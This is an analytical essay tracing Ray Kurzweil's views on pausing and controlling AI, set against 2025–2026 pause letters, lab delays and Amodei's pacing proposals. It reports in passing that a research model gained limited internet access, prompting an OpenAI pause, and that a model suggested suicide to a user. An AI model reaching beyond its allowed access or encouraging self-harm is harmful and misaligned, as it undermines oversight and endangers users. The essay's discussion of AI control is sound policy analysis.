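In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a much more ambitious demand. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The statement set no end date. In Kurzweil's terms, this seems clearly to be broad relinquishment, because superintelligence is the purpose of the whole development he describes. His complaint about vagueness is also more serious here than in 2023, since nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence.

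In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They took Kurzweil's coordination problem seriously and asked for help solving it so that companies could slow down.

OpenAI then showed that a leading company could stop briefly without waiting for its rivals. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August it had also announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Like the moratoriums Kurzweil had accepted in 2005, the September pause was short and dealt with a particular fault. OpenAI released a new leading model in November, so it evidently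 hadn't fallen far behind, but an eleven-day pause is weak evidence of what a six-month pause would do.

Amodei shares most of Kurzweil's reasons for opposing a pause but still wants to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes that people can build AI safely. But he thinks this is the most dangerous stage, and that developers must "slow down enough to navigate it safely." Kurzweil's reasons for opposing a pause therefore don't rule out slowing down.

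Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access like that of employees. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and create a way to pace the most advanced models. The proposal is a fair example of what "more tailored" could mean, and is far more specific than anything in Kurzweil's reply. But it would also delay progress on purpose, since Amodei wants Congress to make every leading lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

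Anthropic has taken some of these steps on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei says that no security incident led to the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary.

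Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the day training begins. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. The pause letter's signatories had asked for a "verifiable" pause to avoid this problem, because a rival who can't confirm that a company has stopped has little reason to stop too.

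The same newsletter has evidence for and against Kurzweil's claim about falling behind. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, though they don't seem to have seen it as a disaster.

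Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will push its competitors to match them, and admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company racing to stay ahead also pushes its competitors to race, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the leader's voluntary delays might help safety less than its speed harms it.

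Two other events of 2026 support Kurzweil on coordination. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he wanted to beat China. That month, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Companies that want to pause together now have to worry about competition law as well as their rivals. A government order, which the 2023 signatories had requested as a fallback, would largely avoid the legal problem, but the American government doesn't want to slow down.

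Even so, Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't limit training, but countries that won't tell each other about accidents are unlikely to allow inspections.

Kurzweil seems not to have commented publicly on any of these proposals. When la Repubblica asked him at the end of 2024 how people should prepare for the Singularity, he still favoured "letting it progress, but protecting our social institutions".

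## Did his optimism about controlling AI change between 2005 and 2024?

Kurzweil became more hopeful about controlling AI, but the change is smaller than it looks. In 2005 he wrote that control was impossible, and by 2024 he was saying that failure wasn't certain, though he expected a good future all along. His views on what society should do changed more, mostly years before ChatGPT.

"Optimism" can mean three separate beliefs here: that the future will be good, that engineers can control AI, or that society will manage the risk. In 2005 Kurzweil thought nobody could control a superintelligence, but he still expected a good future because he hoped the AI would share human values.

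### The two books side by side

| | 2005 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| Can people control AI? | Intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" | "We are not doomed to failure in controlling these perils" |
| Is there a useful technical programme? | "No purely technical strategy" would work, and friendly AI was "useful for discussion" | "Eliciting latent knowledge" is "promising", and three other methods may help |
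| What is the main safeguard? | Good values in society, which AI will absorb | "Our human governance and social institutions" |
| What should governments do? | Fund defences, approve medicines faster, and not try to control AI in secret | Put the new AI rules into practice and learn quickly from mistakes |
| What is the verdict? | The strategy for AI is "certainly not foolproof" | "Cautiously optimistic" |

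In 2005 Kurzweil was judging only his strategy for AI, but his 2024 verdict follows a passage that also covers biotechnology and nanotechnology. He was already fairly confident about those two in 2005, so some of the apparent rise in optimism may come from grouping them with AI.

### Did he always expect a good future?

Kurzweil remained optimistic, but he always added that the path to a good outcome would be dangerous. In Playboy's *Ray Kurzweil* (May 2016), the interviewer told him that his forecasts sounded terrifying. Kurzweil blamed Hollywood for the idea of "us versus the machines" and said that people would use AI to extend their reach, as they had used every other tool.

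He was more sombre the following year, when Lev-Ram asked him about Elon Musk's warning that AI threatened humanity (*Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, 2017). Kurzweil agreed that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were "potentially existential risks", though he thought history showed that technology had helped people more than it had hurt them.

The caution in Kurzweil's "cautiously optimistic" was not new in 2024. In a late 2017 conversation, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he was optimistic that "we'll make it through", but less so that there would be no "difficult episodes". His example was the Second World War, in which, he said, 50 million people died. That was about 2 percent of the people then alive, and the same share today would be about 180 million. Humanity could therefore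 make it through, in Kurzweil's sense, even if a disaster killed more people than any war has.

### Did he come to think that engineers could control AI?

Kurzweil discussed this at some length at a summit in Los Angeles in March 2023, the same week as the pause letter. According to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil Q&A* (2024), an audience member had asked ChatGPT for a tough question and read out the result, which was how people could make sure that AI systems were always transparent and accountable.

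Kurzweil replied, "I'm not sure that's really the right thing." He said he couldn't always predict what other people would do either, but he tried to spend time with those whose aims he understood. He thought that people should teach machines good values too. He conceded that nobody can really predict what large language models will do, but said that "we are actually sharing our values with them."

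This fairly describes how friends trust each other. But friends are about equally intelligent, have usually known each other for years, and can do only limited damage if they turn out to be dishonest. None of that would be true of a new superintelligence. The answer is also very close to his 2005 strategy of hoping that AI would pick up good values from the society around it.

Kurzweil's doubt about whether transparency was the right aim can be compatible with his praise, in the book he finished that year, for research on eliciting latent knowledge. Someone who has given up on predicting what an AI will do can still want it to answer questions honestly.

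Kurzweil also said at the summit, "I am optimistic, but I'm also worried about it." He said he could imagine AI in the power of somebody who wants to control us, either a human "or any other type of entity". That could include an AI that itself seeks power, a danger he hardly mentions in the extract from the 2024 book.

Interviewers have since asked him directly about losing control of AI, and his answers have been vague. In June 2024, Ira Flatow of Science Friday asked him how people could make progress without losing control of it, and whether he expected it to take over. "Well, yes and no," Kurzweil began. He said people needed more guidelines, and that large companies were careful because they would be liable for any great harm. He also claimed that developers put more effort into avoiding problems than into new developments. He made much the same claim to the Guardian about two weeks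 later.

In an October 2024 exchange included in the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), Peter Diamandis told Kurzweil that Musk and Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent and the chance that "we're screwed" at 20 percent, and asked whether that was right. When Diamandis repeated the question, he asked only about a 20 percent chance of "having problems". Kurzweil answered the milder question. He said there would certainly be problems, and compared AI to fire, which cooks food and also burns people. He gave no figure for the chance of catastrophe.

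Kurzweil did give a reason for hope, which is that our methods for dealing with the problems AI causes will improve along with AI. He said people imagine future problems but assume they will have only today's methods for dealing with them. This is reasonable, but it depends on how quickly AI advances. Suppose it takes a year to develop a defence against a new danger. If AI's power doubles every sixteen months, the rate he gives for computing, the AI will be about 1.7 times as powerful by the time the defence is ready. If its power doubles every month, it will be about 4,000 times as powerful, and the defence may be useless.

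Kurzweil expects something like the slower case. When Diamandis asked him whether self-improving AI would set off an "intelligence explosion", a sudden leap in ability, he said no. He expects exponential growth, which accelerates but has no sudden jump. His hope that defences will keep up therefore depends on that forecast, as do his predicted dates. Someone who thinks a leap is likely has much less reason to share that hope.

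In March 2025, an interviewer in Barcelona asked Kurzweil why he was so sure that a superintelligence wouldn't be hostile. "Well, I am not totally optimistic," he said, and mentioned superpowers that might use AI to control people. But he then said that language models were making fewer things up, and that life expectancy had risen from 35 in 1800 to nearly 80. When the interviewer pressed him on whether people would lose control of these systems, Kurzweil replied that information was becoming more positive, and that people find more powerful methods as they create more problems.

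These answers mostly address whether technology does more good than harm, but the question was about control. Longer lives show that earlier technologies helped people, but none of those technologies could have formed a plan of its own. Fewer errors make an AI more useful if its goals are good, but more dangerous if they are bad. Kurzweil could naturally have mentioned one of the several lines of alignment research he had endorsed in his book nine months earlier, but he didn't.

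He came a little closer on a podcast in 2025. TWiT's article *Beyond AGI* quotes him as being "more optimistic that we can avoid the dangers from AI" if people train AI to mirror human reasoning and advance their ethical ideals. Training an AI to reason as people do is at least a technical aim, and it resembles imitative generalization, one of the methods in the 2024 book. But Kurzweil had just been talking about nuclear war, so he may only have meant that he was more optimistic about AI than people once were about the bomb. The article is also a summary that an AI wrote and a human edited.

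MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that in a lecture at his old university that October, he concluded that "we are not doomed to fail to control any of these risks". He was back to a double negative that nearly repeats the line from the 2024 book. He no longer claims that control is impossible, but he hasn't said how likely it is or how anyone would achieve it.

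### Did he come to rely more on society?

Kurzweil's position on governing AI changed more clearly, and earlier. In 2005 he proposed no rules for AI and wrote mainly about the drawbacks of regulation. In his essay *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, which TIME published on 19 December 2014, he recommended the biologists' Asilomar guidelines as a model for AI. There he also called work on governance and social institutions the most important way to keep AI safe. He used nearly the same sentence in the 2024 book.

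By 2017 he wanted some of the guidelines to become law. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that many of the rules for biotechnology had become law, and said, "So I think that's the goal." He wanted people to guide AI and called banning it or slowing it down "not the right approach", a view he repeated in his reply to the pause letter.

Yet he didn't think governments had much power over technology. In September 2017 he told Lev-Ram that social networks and economic trends were shrinking their influence, and that decisions in Washington had "no impact on the basic trends" he tracked. The two views are compatible, since a law might affect how people use AI without slowing it down. But it is awkward to rely on institutions as the main safeguard while expecting them to grow weaker.

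He became less optimistic about one subject, open source. In 2017 he said that open-source data and algorithms, which anyone can use and alter, were generally a good idea, and he praised Google for making TensorFlow open source. He thought open source and cheaper computing would together spread the benefits of technology to everybody. By the end of 2024 he was worried about the small, poorly controlled models he mentioned to la Repubblica, which open source makes easier to build.

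### Did he change his mind, or add to his old argument?

One reading is that Kurzweil came round to alignment research. He went from "no purely technical strategy" in 2005 to naming four technical methods in 2024, and his remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017 suggest that his view was already changing. In 2005 he had found it reassuring that AI would reflect us, but in 2017 he said that systems that learn from people also pick up their prejudices, which engineers would have to address. He described efforts to "debias" AI and said that researchers can correct for these prejudices, so the AI might end up less biased than the people it learned from.

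On the other reading, Kurzweil's old argument is intact and the research is an addition. He could still have reached "cautiously optimistic" in the extract without the sentences on eliciting latent knowledge, because he also cites the market, the merger, better institutions and the avoidance of nuclear war. Those sentences alone describe one promising project, which would have given him very little reason for optimism.

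His favourite line in interviews is also a short version of the merger argument. In 2017 he said that AI was "not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars". He said it again in March 2023 and at least twice in 2025, and in November 2026 he told Fortune, in *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), that language in machines "did not come from Mars. We created that." He has used the argument for nine years, and he mentions no method from alignment research nearly as often in those interviews.

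Kurzweil was also less hostile to research in the 2005 book than its best-known sentences suggest. He used the word "purely" to rule out a solution that relied on technology alone, and he doesn't propose one now either.

The second reading is therefore closer to the truth, with one important exception. In 2005 Kurzweil thought defences could keep up with viruses and nanobots but not with AI. In the 2024 book he hopes they can keep up with AI too. This reverses his position on the central question, and he doesn't explain in the extract or in these interviews what was wrong with his old rule that a greater intelligence always gets around a lesser one. Perhaps he thinks people will have AI on their side by then, or will have merged with it.

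### Why did he write about it differently in 2024?

The simplest explanation is that alignment research had become a field. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers proposed all four of the methods in the 2024 book, so Kurzweil couldn't have endorsed them in 2005. By writing "infeasible today", he had also left open the possibility that this would change. This explains why he now names technical projects, but not why he dropped his rule about greater and lesser intelligence, which none of the four methods has refuted.

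Language models gave him more concrete things to worry about. In his March 2023 talk, he mentioned a model that, while discussing suicide, suggested the user might try it. But on the whole, the models seem to have reassured him. He said he had used them close to a thousand times without seeing anything racist or sexist, though he acknowledged that this might be because of how he asked his questions.

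A thousand good answers are still consistent with as many as 0.3 percent of answers being offensive. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, which puts the highest plausible rate of something that has never happened in *n* independent trials at about 3/*n*. Kurzweil mentioned in the same talk that ChatGPT had over 100 million users. If each of them asked one question, that rate would produce 300,000 offensive answers.

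Language models arrived too late to explain most of the change. Kurzweil already called unfriendly AI an existential risk in 2005 and was relying on institutions in 2014.

Another possibility is that TIME's editors made Kurzweil sound more hopeful. Editors can cut qualifications when they adapt a text, so the absence of his old rule from the extract is only weak evidence that he has given it up. But editing can't explain his interest in alignment research, because the extract names only one of the four methods. He has also repeated the extract's most hopeful lines in his own talks. In Barcelona he said that AI would "radically enhance our ability to deal with" the threats it creates, and at MIT he used the line about not being doomed.

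The last explanation is his job at Google, which he joined between the two books. The timing fits, but he was already defending the open market and opposing broad limits on technology in 2005. He later added support for AI laws and safety research, which would be surprising if he were simply protecting his employer, although a large company does gain something by sounding responsible.

His other business interests are now more closely related to the merger of humans and AI that he predicts. MIT SHASS reported in October 2025 that he had become chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics company he co-founded, and in November 2026 Fortune introduced him as an adviser to Subsense, which works on brain–computer interfaces. These posts didn't give him the idea, since he was predicting the merger long before he held either, but they may give him a reason not to doubt it.

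Fortune paired questions about the Singularity with statements from six people. It quoted Sam Altman on whether people can align AI with human values. He says he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have "sufficiently solved alignment". It quoted Kurzweil on whether people should merge with AI. He answered that people have always expanded how they think, and that this is "the definition of humans". The editors chose the pairings, so they don't prove that Kurzweil had nothing to say about alignment.
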